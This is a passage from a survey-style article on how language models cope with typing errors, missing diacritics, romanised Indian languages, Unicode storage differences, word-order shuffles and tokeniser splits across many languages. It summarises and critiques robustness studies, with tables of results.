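| Edit | Share of real keyboard errors | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Space deleted | 43.5% | 0.2 |
| Letter replaced with one from a nearby key | 39.5% | 3.3 |
| Final consonant dropped | 19.6% | 3.8 |
| Letter repeated | 12.9% | 1.4 |
| Letters swapped within a block | 3.9% | 4.2 |

A test that gives all five kinds of error equal weight would misjudge the effect of ordinary typing, because the most common error did almost no harm and the rarest did the most. There were also fewer space edits, since Lee and Lee set the rate for these edits as a share of the spaces, and a Korean sentence has several syllables for each space. In their example sentence, a 25% rate changes two of the 11 syllables but only one of the three spaces.

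Dropping a final consonant always leaves a well-formed block, which makes the error hard to spot. In a question about stock dividends, a dropped consonant turned "explanation" into "signature", and a Korean correction program did not correct it. Asking the models to reason step by step raised their scores on both clean and perturbed questions. But for three of the four models, it widened the gap between clean questions and those with replaced letters, so it did not make those three more robust. The scores of two larger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, also fell more with edits inside blocks than with missing spaces.

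### Sound-alike and look-alike letters in Indic scripts

*Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?* (Ghosh, Dabre and Bhattacharyya, 2025) compares random letter changes with changes that people or software might plausibly make. It covers sentiment classification, paraphrase detection and inference, and 12 languages (Assamese, Bengali, Bodo, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu).

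They built two kinds of linguistic perturbation:

- Sound-alike changes replace a short vowel with its long counterpart or the reverse, a consonant with another made in the same part of the mouth (such as *k* with *kh* or *g*), or one *s*-like sound with another.
- Look-alike changes replace a character with one of similar shape, or swap the parts of a joined consonant. An expert compiled lists of similar characters for nine scripts, and several linguists reviewed them.

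Random changes replaced a vowel with any other vowel or a consonant with any other consonant. All three used a search much like TextFooler's, but the candidates to replace each word were copies of it with one character changed. Unlike TextFooler, the search also altered function words, partly because these languages had no reliable lists of them. It rejected altered texts that scored below 0.6 on automatic measures of similarity to the original.

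The models were four relatives of BERT with 110 to 278 million parameters. The table gives their accuracy on sentiment, averaged over languages.

| Model | Clean | Random | Sound-alike | Look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicBERT v2 | 93.7% | 19.4% | 27.6% | 46.2% |
| MuRIL | 85.5% | 10.1% | 18.9% | 23.4% |
| XLM-R | 81.4% | 17.6% | 23.7% | 37.3% |
| Multilingual BERT | 63.6% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 20.8% |

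Random changes also did the most damage in the other two tasks. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that models are slightly less susceptible to linguistic perturbations than to non-linguistic ones. The difference may come from the number of candidates available to each attack rather than from an ability of the models to recognize letters that sound or look alike. For IndicBERT on the sentiment task, the search had an average of 5.0 random candidates per word, 3.6 sound-alikes and 1.3 look-alikes, and the attacks with more candidates did more damage. As Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge, more candidates give an attack more chances to succeed. Giving each attack the same number of candidates would show whether any difference remains.

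The number of possible substitutions also varies by language. Tamil script has far fewer consonant letters than Hindi and doesn't have separate letters for *k*, *kh* and *g*. Replacing consonants with similar-sounding ones lowered IndicBERT's accuracy from 95.8% to 37.6% in Hindi but only from 94.8% to 92.2% in Tamil, where it altered just 2.4% of the words. Changing Tamil vowels instead lowered accuracy to 34.6%.

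Readability also explains part of the difference between the attacks. Three native speakers each judged 50 altered sentences in Hindi and 50 in Bengali. Random changes lowered the speakers' accuracy on Bengali sentiment from 98% to 68%, while sound-alike changes lowered it from 91% to 82%. The comparison favours the sound-alike changes because the speakers heard those sentences as recordings but read the look-alike ones, and a listener may hardly notice a vowel that is slightly too long.

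The four Dravidian languages (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu) were generally the most robust, and Bodo, the only Sino-Tibetan language tested, was the least. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the models had been trained on little Bodo, and that one wrong character matters less in a long Dravidian word. The average word in the sentiment data has 8.8 characters in Malayalam and 4.2 in Hindi. Ghosh and colleagues had also planned to test changed word endings, but the linguistic resources they needed weren't good enough.

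### Errors made through an input method

Replacing Chinese characters with homophones imitates some typing errors, but it leaves out the software that converts keystrokes into characters. For *READIN*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had people re-enter the test questions instead. The tasks were deciding whether two customer questions mean the same thing, reading comprehension, turning questions into database queries, and translation into English. Three people typed each item in Pinyin, each with a different input method. Three speakers from different dialect regions also read each item aloud, and a commercial speech recogniser turned the recordings into text.

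The typed errors arose in several ways:

- *Wrong choice from the list.* "Mileage" and "course of events" are both *licheng* without tone marks, and the typist picked the wrong one.
- *Lost syllable boundary.* *Tí é*, "raise a credit limit", came out as *tiē*, "stick", which has the same letters.
- *Ambiguous abbreviation.* One typist entered *yjl* for *yào jìnlì*, "must do our best", and got *yào jìliàng*, "drug dosage".
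- *Swapped keys.* *Er*, "two", became *re*, "hot", in a question about Detroit's Second Baptist Church.

In a sample of 240 typed items, 56% of the errors came from choosing the wrong word and 44% from wrong Pinyin. Spoken errors often came from accents, as when a speaker's tone turned *huā*, "flower", into *huà*, "picture". Two judges compared the typed errors with automatic homophone replacements and found the typed ones more plausible 87.5% of the time. The automatic method often changed one character inside a word, whereas an input method usually offers whole words.

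A Chinese version of RoBERTa answered 69.8% of the clean reading questions correctly, 60.8% of the typed ones and 56.0% of the spoken ones. It answered all three typed versions correctly for 46.7% of the questions.

A single average can mislead, as the results for paired customer questions show. On pairs with the same meaning, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 42.8% with typed errors and to 27.8% with spoken ones. On pairs with different meanings, accuracy rose from 65.8% to 81.9% with typed errors and to 87.8% with spoken ones. Si and colleagues explain that the model had learned to treat shared characters as a sign that two questions meant the same thing. Re-entering the two questions separately left them with fewer characters in common, so the model answered "different" more often.

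Typing errors affected about 18% of characters, which is probably more than in most messages people send. Si and colleagues required a speed of about 40 characters a minute and didn't allow corrections. They tested whether the errors were plausible, but not whether the sentences kept their meaning. In the sentence with the drug dosage, "prevent" also became "develop", so a model that translated the new sentence faithfully would lose points.

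### Marks that writers leave out

A diacritic is a mark added to a letter, such as an accent, a dot or a vowel sign. Depending on the language, leaving out a diacritic can be normal, can be a spelling mistake or can turn the word into a different one.

Arabic vowel marks are optional. *Do Diacritics Matter?* (Inoue, Alhafni and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection in which 82.6% of words in children's books have at least one mark, against 1.3% in news. Without marks, *kātib*, "writer", and *kātaba*, "he corresponded", look the same, and readers rely on context. Leaving out the hamza, a mark for a catch in the throat, does count as a spelling error. Farsi also normally omits short vowels, so *krm* can stand for *kerm*, "worm", or *karam*, "generosity".

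In Polish and Turkish, diacritical marks are part of the spelling. Polish *łaska* means "grace" and *laska* means "stick", while Turkish *öldü* means "he died" and *oldu* means "it happened". People still leave the marks out. Gorman and Pinter (2024), in *Don't Touch My Diacritics*, give the example of a Polish speaker who types *l* for *ł* because *ł* is hard to enter on the device. Without marks, Romanian *față* ("face"), *fată* ("girl") and *fata* ("the girl") are all written *fata*. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which presents a family of Romanian models, calls missing marks one of the largest avoidable defects in the web text it examined. A model trained on such text may have encountered the unmarked spelling more often. Gorman and Pinter cite a study in which a medical model defined Romanian terms better when they were written without their marks.

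Removing diacritical marks is a weak test in Arabic, where adding them can lower a model's score much more. Inoue and colleagues ran nine models on three Arabic benchmarks in their original form, with all marks removed, and with marks added to every word by a program. The average score was 62.8% on the original questions, 62.7% without marks, and 56.2% with full marks. Removal changed little in two of the benchmarks, where only 1.2% to 1.5% of words had marks. But even on questions with at least one mark, removal lowered the average only from 67.4% to 67.0%.

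The loss from full marking varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 58.4% to 46.0%, while GPT-4o fell from 87.2% to 86.5%. The marking program gets about one word in nine wrong, which may explain some of the loss, but GPT-4o's small drop on the same texts suggests that most questions remained answerable. Full marking also splits words into many more tokens, and Inoue and colleagues link the largest losses to this. Children's books and religious texts use heavy marking, so full marking is a realistic test for a model that has to read them.

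In European languages, the effect of missing diacritics depends on the task. Removing them had the mildest effect of the ten perturbations in the Polish classification tests by Chrabąszcz and colleagues. But Náplava and colleagues found that removing them severely reduced the accuracy of a program for grammatical analysis of Czech, a language in which half of the 26 basic letters can take a diacritic, according to *Diacritics Restoration using BERT with Analysis on Czech language* (2021). They had expected the program to work well without diacritics, because it used a version of BERT that ignores them. They attribute the drop to its other components, which still relied on spellings with diacritics.

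A single missing accent can cause a gender agreement error in translation. Gorman and Pinter tested a Spanish-to-Hebrew translation system on a sentence with a feminine subject. The system translated *burlándose* ("mocking") correctly, but produced a masculine form when the accent was missing. They suspect that the unfamiliar spelling kept the system from connecting the word to its subject.

### Indian languages in Latin letters

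Many people in India type their languages in Latin letters. Hindi speakers, for example, write *aap kaise hain* for "how are you?" (*The Invisible Gap*, 2026). *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of a maternal health service wrote more than 80% of the sampled Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones in Latin letters. One user wrote "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye" to ask what to do in the eighth month of pregnancy. The message contains an English word, drops vowels and spells "what" in two ways. A typo test normally starts from correctly spelled text, but romanised Hindi has no agreed spelling.

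Khullar and colleagues asked models to label each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or too vague to judge. The five strongest models scored on average 1 to 8 points lower on romanised messages than on native-script ones, and up to 24 points lower in Nepali. Because different people wrote the two sets of messages, Khullar and colleagues also had GPT-4o translate 453 health prompts into both scripts. The gap was still 5.4 points on average. Converting the real romanised messages to native script raised GPT-4o's score from 75.9 to 80.1 and Qwen3-80B's from 70.5 to 78.0, about the same as their scores on messages that people had written in native script.

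*RomanLens* (2025) found that language models represent concepts similarly in native and romanised script. This could be true even though models make more errors on romanised messages, because a model can apparently understand the gist of a romanised message and still treat it differently. GPT-4o correctly described the question about the eighth month as a general inquiry, yet labelled it too vague to judge. The strongest models made this mistake on 25.2% of romanised non-emergencies and 12.8% of those in native script.

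Romanised messages often include English words, which can affect a model's score separately from the script. *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR* (2026) compared mixing in English with changing only the script on factual questions. Mixing in English improved accuracy by 10% to 20%, while changing the script helped much less. However, *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) reports that 17 models got steadily worse on romanised instructions as the mixing increased. A tester who changes both script and vocabulary can't tell which one affected the score.

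### Different codes for the same visible character

Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, often allows the same visible text to be stored in more than one way. The letter *é* can be one character or an *e* followed by a separate accent. If a program deletes the last character of *café*, the result is *caf* in the first case and *cafe* in the second. In Korean, which groups letters into syllable blocks, deleting one character removes a whole syllable if each block is stored as one character, but only one letter if the letters are stored separately.

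Two copies of a question can look identical but give a model different input if their characters are stored differently. This happens by accident in professional data. Gorman and Pinter found the Hindi word for "flood" stored in two ways in one collection of annotated sentences. Converting the whole collection to a single form, a step called normalisation, raised a parser's score from 87.09 to 87.38. If a tester's program normalises only the perturbed copy, it adds a second, invisible perturbation.

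Normalisation can also undo an edit. An Arabic letter can carry both a doubling mark and a vowel mark, and Unicode defines a standard order for them. Swapping the two marks changes the stored text, as a typo would, but a reader sees no difference and normalisation restores the standard order.

The usual method for removing diacritics splits letters from their marks and deletes everything that Unicode classes as a nonspacing mark. This works for *é* but not for *ł*, which Unicode does not split into a letter and a mark. Polish *łódź*, "boat", becomes *łodz*, while someone without a Polish keyboard would type *lodz*. In Hindi, the same method deletes the vowel sign in *dūdh*, "milk", but keeps the one in *kām*, because Unicode classes only the first as a nonspacing mark.

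Some cleaning programs also delete invisible characters that affect how letters join. Malayalam, Telugu, Marathi and Sinhala use two of these characters. Gorman and Pinter report that the multilingual model mT5 has no tokens for either, probably because a cleaning step had removed both from its training data.

Testers can avoid most of these accidents by normalising the clean and perturbed texts in the same way and then checking that they still differ. This won't catch every invisible change. In one example from Ghosh and colleagues, the attack replaced the Gujarati letter *ra* in the word for "warm" with the nearly identical digit 2, and IndicBERT stopped recognising a paraphrase. Normalisation leaves the digit in place because Unicode treats it and the letter as unrelated characters.

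## Reordering words

Shuffling a sentence leaves every word intact, but the effect on meaning depends on the language. Swapping the nouns in "The coach supported the player" reverses the roles in English, whereas in Russian the case endings keep them the same. *Igroka podderzhal trener* still means that the coach supported the player. The new order mainly shifts the emphasis, and would suit an answer to "Who supported the player?"

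| Edit | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | The coach supported the player | *Trener podderzhal igroka* |
| Swap the nouns | The player supported the coach: roles reversed | *Igroka podderzhal trener*: same roles, stress on the coach |
| Put the verb first | Supported the coach the player: ungrammatical | *Podderzhal trener igroka*: same roles, storytelling tone |
| Swap a preposition and its noun | "to school" → "school to": ungrammatical | *v shkolu* → *shkolu v*: ungrammatical |

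After the noun swap, a model that reads carefully should change its answer to "Who got support?" in English and keep it in Russian.

Russian word order has limits too. Whole phrases move fairly freely, but a preposition still has to precede its noun, so a program that scatters single words will break most Russian sentences. Some Russian nouns also have the same form whether they are subject or object. *Mat' lyubit doch'* means "The mother loves the daughter", and most readers would take *Doch' lyubit mat'* to mean the reverse.

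A word order can also be grammatical but rare. *Mukayese* (2022), a collection of Turkish benchmarks, lists all six orders of the three words in *Ben okula gidiyorum* ("I am going to school") as valid. But *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) reports that in the texts of another Turkish benchmark, only 3.07% of clauses with both a subject and an object begin with the object or the verb. A model may do worse on these orders simply because it has seen few examples of them.

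### Three shuffles in English, Swedish and Russian

In *Shaking Syntactic Trees on the Sesame Street*, Taktasheva, Mikhailov and Artemova (2021) compared three kinds of reordering in three languages. They built a dataset of 10,000 pairs of original and altered sentences for each of the nine combinations.

- The phrase shuffle rearranges two to four words that form a phrase, as in "He did not go school to yesterday".
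- The clause shuffle rotates larger parts of the sentence around its main verb, as in "That she has been resurrected he manages to tell her".
- The full shuffle puts all the words in random order, as in "Wanted London go she to to".

Rotating the parts of a sentence can produce another well-formed sentence, especially in Russian, which accepts all six orders of subject, verb and object. Taktasheva and colleagues therefore wrote rules by hand for each language to remove rotated sentences that were still well formed, though they describe these rules only for the clause shuffle. Such sentences can be hard to identify. In their own example, the Russian version of the sentence about the resurrected woman is arguably acceptable with a comma after the first clause.

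They tested multilingual BERT and mBART, a model whose training included putting shuffled sentences back in order. Instead of giving the models a task, they tried to recover each sentence's syntax tree, which links every word to the word it depends on. They did this in four steps:

1. They ran the sentence through the model and recorded its attention weights, which control how much the model draws on one word when it processes another.
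2. An algorithm chose the tree with the highest total weight, starting from the correct root word.
3. They counted the share of words with the right link, ignoring the direction and the grammatical type of the link.
4. They subtracted the score for the altered sentence from the score for the original.

In a second version, they replaced the attention weights with a measure of how much each word affects the model's prediction of another.

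The phrase and clause shuffles hardly changed the trees, but the full shuffle often damaged them, lowering the score by 0.33 in one English example. The results also differed by language. In Russian, more of the models' attention heads (the components that compute the weights) were insensitive to the reordering, particularly to the clause shuffle. In Swedish, mBART often produced better trees from the altered sentences than from the originals.

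Taktasheva and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to syntax depends on the language, but these trees are weak evidence for that. The scores they list for the attention method run from 0.20 to 0.42, so most of the links were wrong and shuffling could not lower the accuracy much. They also say the models did worse on Russian, but in their tables the Russian scores for the phrase and full shuffles are mostly higher than the English ones. The Russian sentences in those sets were slightly shorter, which may have made the trees easier to recover.

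The scoring also can't detect when roles are reversed. "The coach supported the player" and "The player supported the coach" have the same links, since both nouns attach to the verb. A model could get a perfect score on both without identifying who supported whom.

In all three languages, however, the models assigned lower probability to sentences as the shuffling became more severe.

### Local and global damage

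A shuffle can separate neighbouring letters, move text a long way, or do both. *Local Structure Matters Most* (Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) measured the two effects separately in English. It defines local structure as which characters are next to each other, and global structure as each character's position in the whole text.

For local structure they used chrF, the character-overlap score from the tests on word endings, and counted only pairs of neighbouring characters. For global structure they introduced the index displacement count. If a text has $k$ characters, and character $j$ moves from position $p(j)$ to position $p'(j)$, then

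$$\text{IDC} = \frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k} |p'(j) - p(j)|$$

This measure is the average distance a character moves, as a share of the text's length. It is 0 for unchanged text and about 0.5 for fully reversed text.

The headline "dog bit man" has 11 characters, counting spaces. Changing it to "man bit dog" moves six letters eight places each and leaves the other characters where they were, so the IDC is 48/121, or 0.40. Eight of the ten pairs of neighbouring characters are preserved, so chrF is 0.80. Swapping the first two letters of each word instead gives "odg ibt amn". This moves six letters one place each, so the IDC is 6/121, or 0.05. But only two of the ten pairs are preserved (the *g* and the *t* with the spaces after them), so chrF is 0.20.

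Neither number measures how much the meaning has changed. The first edit reverses who bit whom but leaves most of the local structure intact. A patient reader can still work out from the second that the dog did the biting, even though that edit destroys most of the local structure.

Clouâtre and colleagues applied 49 perturbations to GLUE, a set of English language tasks, and found that models' scores correlated strongly with chrF but only weakly with the IDC. This held for several model designs, with and without pretraining. The result helps explain why earlier researchers had found models surprisingly insensitive to word order, since shuffling whole words moves letters far but keeps most neighbouring letters together.

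They then repeated the work in other languages. For *Local Structure Matters Most in Most Languages* (Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2022), they used three kinds of perturbation:

- A full shuffle put all the units in random order.
- A phrase shuffle cut the text into chunks of random length and shuffled the chunks.
- Neighbour flipping swapped units with the ones beside them at a chosen rate.

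The shuffled units were subwords or characters. Shuffling whole words would have required software to identify them, which would have limited the choice of languages. Counting the different rates, there were 43 settings, including the unaltered text.

They tested multilingual BERT, XLM-R and Canine on eight tasks. Canine reads characters directly, without a tokeniser. For most tasks they used zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, training each model on the task in clean English and testing it in other languages without further training. They perturbed only the test text.

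Local damage again predicted the loss of performance much better than global damage did. The pattern also held when shuffling intact subwords, and for Canine, which has no subwords to break. The breaking of words into unfamiliar tokens by scrambled letters is therefore probably not the whole explanation.

The link between local damage and performance was weaker in languages written in Chinese characters, and neighbour flipping did less harm. At its worst, flipping left an average score of 0.08 in these languages and 0.03 in those with Latin script. Clouâtre and colleagues point out that a program can scramble "water" into "rtawe", but the Chinese character for water stays intact wherever it is moved.

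The other exception was PAWS-X, a task in which a model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases. Its sentence pairs share most of their words, so the model has to distinguish phrases such as "a flight from Oslo to Rome" and "a flight from Rome to Oslo". Moving words a long way lowered performance even when most neighbours stayed together. Local damage also mattered, since performance closely followed chrF when Clouâtre and colleagues looked only at neighbour flipping, which moves text very little.

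### How far the claim of 120 languages goes

Clouâtre and colleagues say that their English findings broadly hold in over 120 languages. Only one of the eight tasks covers that many.

| Task | Languages |
|---|---|
| Tatoeba: finding a translation | 122 |
| XNLI: inference | 15 |
| XCOPA: common-sense reasoning | 11 |
| PAWS-X: recognising paraphrases | 7 |
| WPR: ranking web pages | 7 |
| BUCC: finding a translation | 5 |
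| QAM: text classification | 3 |
| QADSM: text classification | 3 |

The other seven tasks would cover only 51 languages even if no two shared one, so for at least 71 languages the evidence comes from Tatoeba alone.

A model can also pass the Tatoeba test easily without encoding who did what. The model turns a shuffled sentence into a vector, and a program looks for the nearest vector among those of clean English sentences. If only one English sentence mentions a coach and a player, the words alone can be enough to match it.

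Sentence vectors may carry little information about roles, meaning who does what to whom. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared the vectors of English sentences in four models, including BERT and Llama 2. They paired "The lawyer saved the author" with "The author was saved by the lawyer", which has the same roles, and with "The author saved the lawyer", which reverses them. Similarity between the vectors reflected whether the sentences shared a grammatical structure but not whether they shared roles, whereas people's similarity ratings did reflect roles. Some attention heads in the models tracked roles reliably, so the information was present but had little influence on the vector as a whole.

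The similarity filters used in synonym attacks could therefore also let through an English sentence with its roles reversed.

The multilingual result is therefore well supported for a few tasks in up to 15 languages. In the other languages, it shows that scrambling neighbouring characters makes a sentence's translation harder to find, which is weak evidence about whether a model uses word order or case to identify roles.

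### Do models use word order at all?

In 2021, Sinha and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa on English text with the words of each sentence shuffled. On GLUE, these models scored on average only 3.3 points lower than a normal one. This seemed to suggest that a model could do without word order.

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) examined the same models in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* and found that they had learned something about normal word order after all. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal representations which of two words came first in an ordinary sentence. It was right 80% of the time for the normal model and 72% for the one trained on shuffled words. For a model without position embeddings, which encode each token's position, it was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

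Part of the explanation is that Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into subwords, so the pieces of each word stayed together in the right order. A model could learn from these pieces that neighbouring tokens belong together. Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance.

The results also depended on the task. Ravishankar and colleagues tested the models on harder English tasks, and on six of them the model trained on shuffled words lost an average of 8.1 points. On WinoGrande, where guessing gets 50%, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 55.7%. Tasks of this kind ask what a pronoun refers to, as in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." To work out that "he" is Sid, a reader has to know who did the explaining, and in English word order shows this.

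They add that order is crucial here particularly because the form of an English word shows so little about its role in the sentence. In Russian, Mark would be *Marku*, with an ending that shows he received the explanation. The same task could therefore depend much less on word order in Russian than in English.

These findings are compatible with those of Clouâtre and colleagues. Models rely heavily on which words and letters are close together, and they use the order of the whole sentence when a task requires it, but many benchmark questions don't. If accuracy barely falls after a shuffle, the model may be ignoring word order, or the words alone may be enough to answer the question. A tester can distinguish between these explanations by asking people to answer the shuffled questions.

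### Random shuffles in case-marking languages

If models used case endings to work out words' grammatical roles, shuffling word order might do less harm in Russian than in English. Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, looked for this effect in five languages. They hid one content word in each sentence, reordered the sentence, and checked whether multilingual BERT or XLM-R could restore the exact word.

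The three perturbations were a full shuffle, a partial shuffle that moved only content words, and a swap of words with others that depend on them, such as a verb with its object. The table shows the relative drop in XLM-R's accuracy and, for the two milder perturbations, the share of words that changed position.

| Language | Full shuffle: drop | Content words: moved | Content words: drop | Dependent swaps: moved | Dependent swaps: drop |
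|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98% | 16% | 45% | 46% | 74% |
| German | 96% | 17% | 42% | 34% | 50% |
| Spanish | 96% | 20% | 48% | 45% | 70% |
| Russian | 96% | 27% | 50% | 57% | 73% |
| Chinese | 92% | 27% | 54% | 48% | 66% |

The full shuffle nearly wiped out accuracy in every language, in Russian as much as in English. Feldman and colleagues conclude that word order is the dominant cue for these models and that word endings don't make up for its loss. They note that the swaps reduced accuracy less in German, and suggest that the language's word endings and function words helped.

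A simpler explanation for German is that the swaps moved only 34% of the words. Adjusting for the number of words moved also gives no sign that case endings helped in Russian. For each percentage point of words moved, the partial shuffle lowered accuracy by 2.8% in English and 1.9% in Russian, while the swaps lowered it by 1.6% and 1.3%. The smaller losses in Russian are consistent with protection from case endings, but the losses in Chinese, which has no case endings, were almost the same, at 2.0% and 1.4%. This adjustment is crude, since damage need not grow in proportion to the number of words moved.

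The task was also harder in Russian, because the model had to restore the right ending as well as the right word. And the shuffles broke up phrases that Russian keeps together, so they didn't test the freedom of word order that Russian speakers use. Feldman and colleagues tried Turkish too, but the models restored so few words in normal sentences that the results were unusable.

In *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on reordered text. They used European Parliament speeches in ten languages, five with fairly free word order (Czech, Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian and Latvian) and five with fairly fixed order (Danish, English, French, Portuguese and Swedish).

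They controlled the strength of the shuffle with a single number, $\theta$. If $d(\pi)$ is the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that would restore the original order, a rearrangement $\pi$ has the probability

$$P(\pi) = \frac{e^{-\theta d(\pi)}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A large positive $\theta$ keeps sentences close to the original, and at 0 every order is equally likely. "The robot paints the cat" might become "robot the paints cat the", which is two swaps away. They drew one rearrangement for each sentence length and applied it to every sentence of that length, so a model could in principle learn the new order.

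Irregular word order made every language harder to predict, but free-order languages were no more robust than fixed-order ones ($p = 0.55$). Vocabulary statistics, such as how much of the text the most common words cover, predicted the results better than whether a language had free or fixed order. This correlation comes from only ten languages, all European, so it needs testing on others. The experiment measures how easily a model learns a reordered language, which may differ from how well a trained model handles an unexpected order.

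When Mayer Martins and colleagues shuffled subword tokens instead of whole words, the text became harder to predict in every language, but especially in the Baltic, Slavic and Uralic ones, where words tend to split into more pieces. Czech *maluje*, "paints", might split into *ma* and *luje*, which the shuffle can then separate. A program that shuffles tokens therefore breaks up words as well as changing their order, and it does so more in some languages than in others.

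### Reorderings that speakers accept

A fairer test in a case-marking language uses only word orders that its speakers accept. *TurBLiMP* (Başar, Padovani and colleagues, 2025) does this for Turkish. The benchmark uses pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, scored as in *MultiBLiMP*. In one type of pair, the sentences differ only in the case ending on the object, and the benchmark includes pairs of this type in all six orders of subject, object and verb. The correct ending stays the same, so a model that has learned Turkish case should choose it in every order.

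In the main benchmark, one Gemma 3 model chose the right ending for the object of a simple verb 99.1% of the time, compared with 82.5% for Qwen2.5. Başar and colleagues report that even the best models were less accurate when the word order changed. Some of these orders are rare in Turkish text, so the drop could come from unfamiliar word order as well as from poor handling of case.

A more recent model did better in a small test. Lukauskas (2026), in *Lost in Compression*, wrote 75 short Lithuanian passages with a key sentence that put the object first, so that only the case endings showed who had acted. GPT-5.4-mini identified the actor every time, as it did in English versions with the usual word order. When a compression program had removed about two-thirds of the text, accuracy fell to 82.7% in Lithuanian and 98.7% in English. The model never reversed the roles, and each time it was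 wrong, it answered that the passage didn't state who had acted.

The result suggests that a current model can use case endings to understand sentences with unusual word order, but the questions made the task easy. They already named the person acted on, with the object ending, so that person was an unlikely choice for the actor. Lukauskas calls the results preliminary and plans a version with neutral questions, the same nouns in both roles, and Lithuanian sentences in the usual order for comparison.

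## How tokenisers change the effect of the same edit

The same typo can give two models different inputs, because each tokeniser has its own vocabulary, or list of tokens. A typo in Turkish may also change the input more than a similar one in English.

### What one typo does to the tokens

GPT-2's tokeniser uses byte-pair encoding and has learned enough merges to join the six letters of a common word such as "doctor" into one token. If a typist swaps the last two letters, the tokeniser can still build *doct* and *ro*, but it has no merge that joins them because "doctro" hardly ever occurs in ordinary text. The model then receives two tokens, neither of which is the one that represented "doctor" in its training data.

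*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) lists how several tokenisers, named after the models that use them, split this word and the Turkish *saatteki*, "in the hour". The Turkish word consists of *saat* (hour), *-te* (in) and *-ki*, which lets the phrase describe a noun. The middle ending is *-de* after most sounds and *-te* after a *t*, so *saatdeki* is an easy mistake.

| Tokeniser | *doctor* → *doctro* | *saatteki* → *saatdeki* |
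|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | doctor → doct + ro | sa + at + te + ki → sa + at + d + eki |
| GPT-4o | doctor → doct + ro | s + aat + te + ki → s + aat + de + ki |
| Llama 3.2 | doctor → do + ct + ro | sa + atte + ki → sa + at + deki |
| Multilingual BERT | doctor → doc + tro | saat + tek + i → saat + deki |

The misspelling turns the English word from one familiar token into two or three odd ones. The Turkish word is already split when spelt correctly, and most of the cuts ignore its grammar. Llama's tokeniser splits *saat* in the middle and joins its second half to the ending. Misspelling the Turkish word moves the cuts, and sometimes improves them. The tokenisers of BLOOM and Gemma 2 cut the correct word into *sa*, *atte* and *ki*, but the misspelt one into *saat*, *de* and *ki*, its three meaningful parts.

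A stranger case is *ineğin*, "the cow's", which a learner might write as *inekin* because the word for cow is *inek*. Multilingual BERT's tokeniser can't build the correct form from its vocabulary, so it replaces the whole word with a marker for unknown words, but it can split the misspelling into *in* and *ekin*. With this tokeniser, the example breaks the assumption behind perturbation tests that the clean text is easier to read.

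A misplaced space can do as much damage as a wrong letter. Llama's tokeniser splits *gün sayısı* ("number of days") into two tokens. If the space moves one letter to the right, giving *güns ayısı*, the tokeniser splits it into four: *gü*, *ns*, *ay* and *ısı*. One of these, *ay*, is the Turkish word for "month", which could confuse a model answering a question about days.

ByT5 avoids this kind of break-up. Its tokens are bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte and a letter such as *ğ* takes two. "Doctor" and "doctro" are each six tokens, and they differ only in the order of the last two.

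An edit can also cause errors without splitting a word into several tokens. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is", 6 of their 14 models stopped giving the right answer, although both words exist as single tokens.

### Measuring the disturbance

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how much edits change the token sequence. At the same nominal rate, replacing random characters changed the sequence 4 to 10 times as much as deleting whole words. Some of that difference arises because one rate counts characters and the other counts words. Replacing 10% of characters gives a five-letter word a 41% chance of containing at least one error, whereas deleting 10% of words leaves the other 90% unchanged.

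Their comparison between models is more informative, because every model faced the same noise. They took nine models that turn sentences into vectors and measured how well the similarity of those vectors matched human judgments. If $\varepsilon$ is the share of words or characters affected, the score $\rho$ fell approximately as

$$\frac{\rho(\varepsilon)}{\rho(0)} = e^{-k\varepsilon}$$

where a larger $k$ means faster decline. For deleted words, $k$ was between 1.41 and 1.57 in all nine models, so each kept about 86% of its score with a tenth of the words missing. For replaced characters it ranged from 5.68 to 8.70. With a tenth of the characters wrong, the most robust model would keep 57% of its score and the least robust 42%.

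Tao and colleagues attribute this spread to tokenisers. Models that shared a tokeniser differed much less from one another under character noise, and a model that takes characters directly as input stayed robust after the same training as the others. They found a weaker version of the same pattern in 18 ordinary language models. The number of changed tokens only partly measures the damage, because deleting a content word altered a sentence's vector more than misspelling one did, even when both edits changed the token sequence equally. All of these tests used English text.

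### Fourteen models with different tokenisers

Commercial models differ in so many ways that comparing them reveals little about the effect of their tokenisers. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained 14 models that were as alike as possible apart from their tokenisers. All had the same design, with about one billion parameters, not counting the table that stores a vector for each token. Each was trained on about 100 billion tokens: 40 billion in English and 15 billion each in Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. When two tokenisers shared a token, both models started with the same vector for it.

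They wrote 40 easy multiple-choice questions in English, such as "The capital of France is", and kept only those that more than 70% of the models answered correctly. Native speakers translated them into the other four languages and wrote altered versions with changes people really make, such as typing Turkish without its special letters. Smaller sets covered arithmetic and science. The benchmark has 4,941 items, most with unaltered answer choices.

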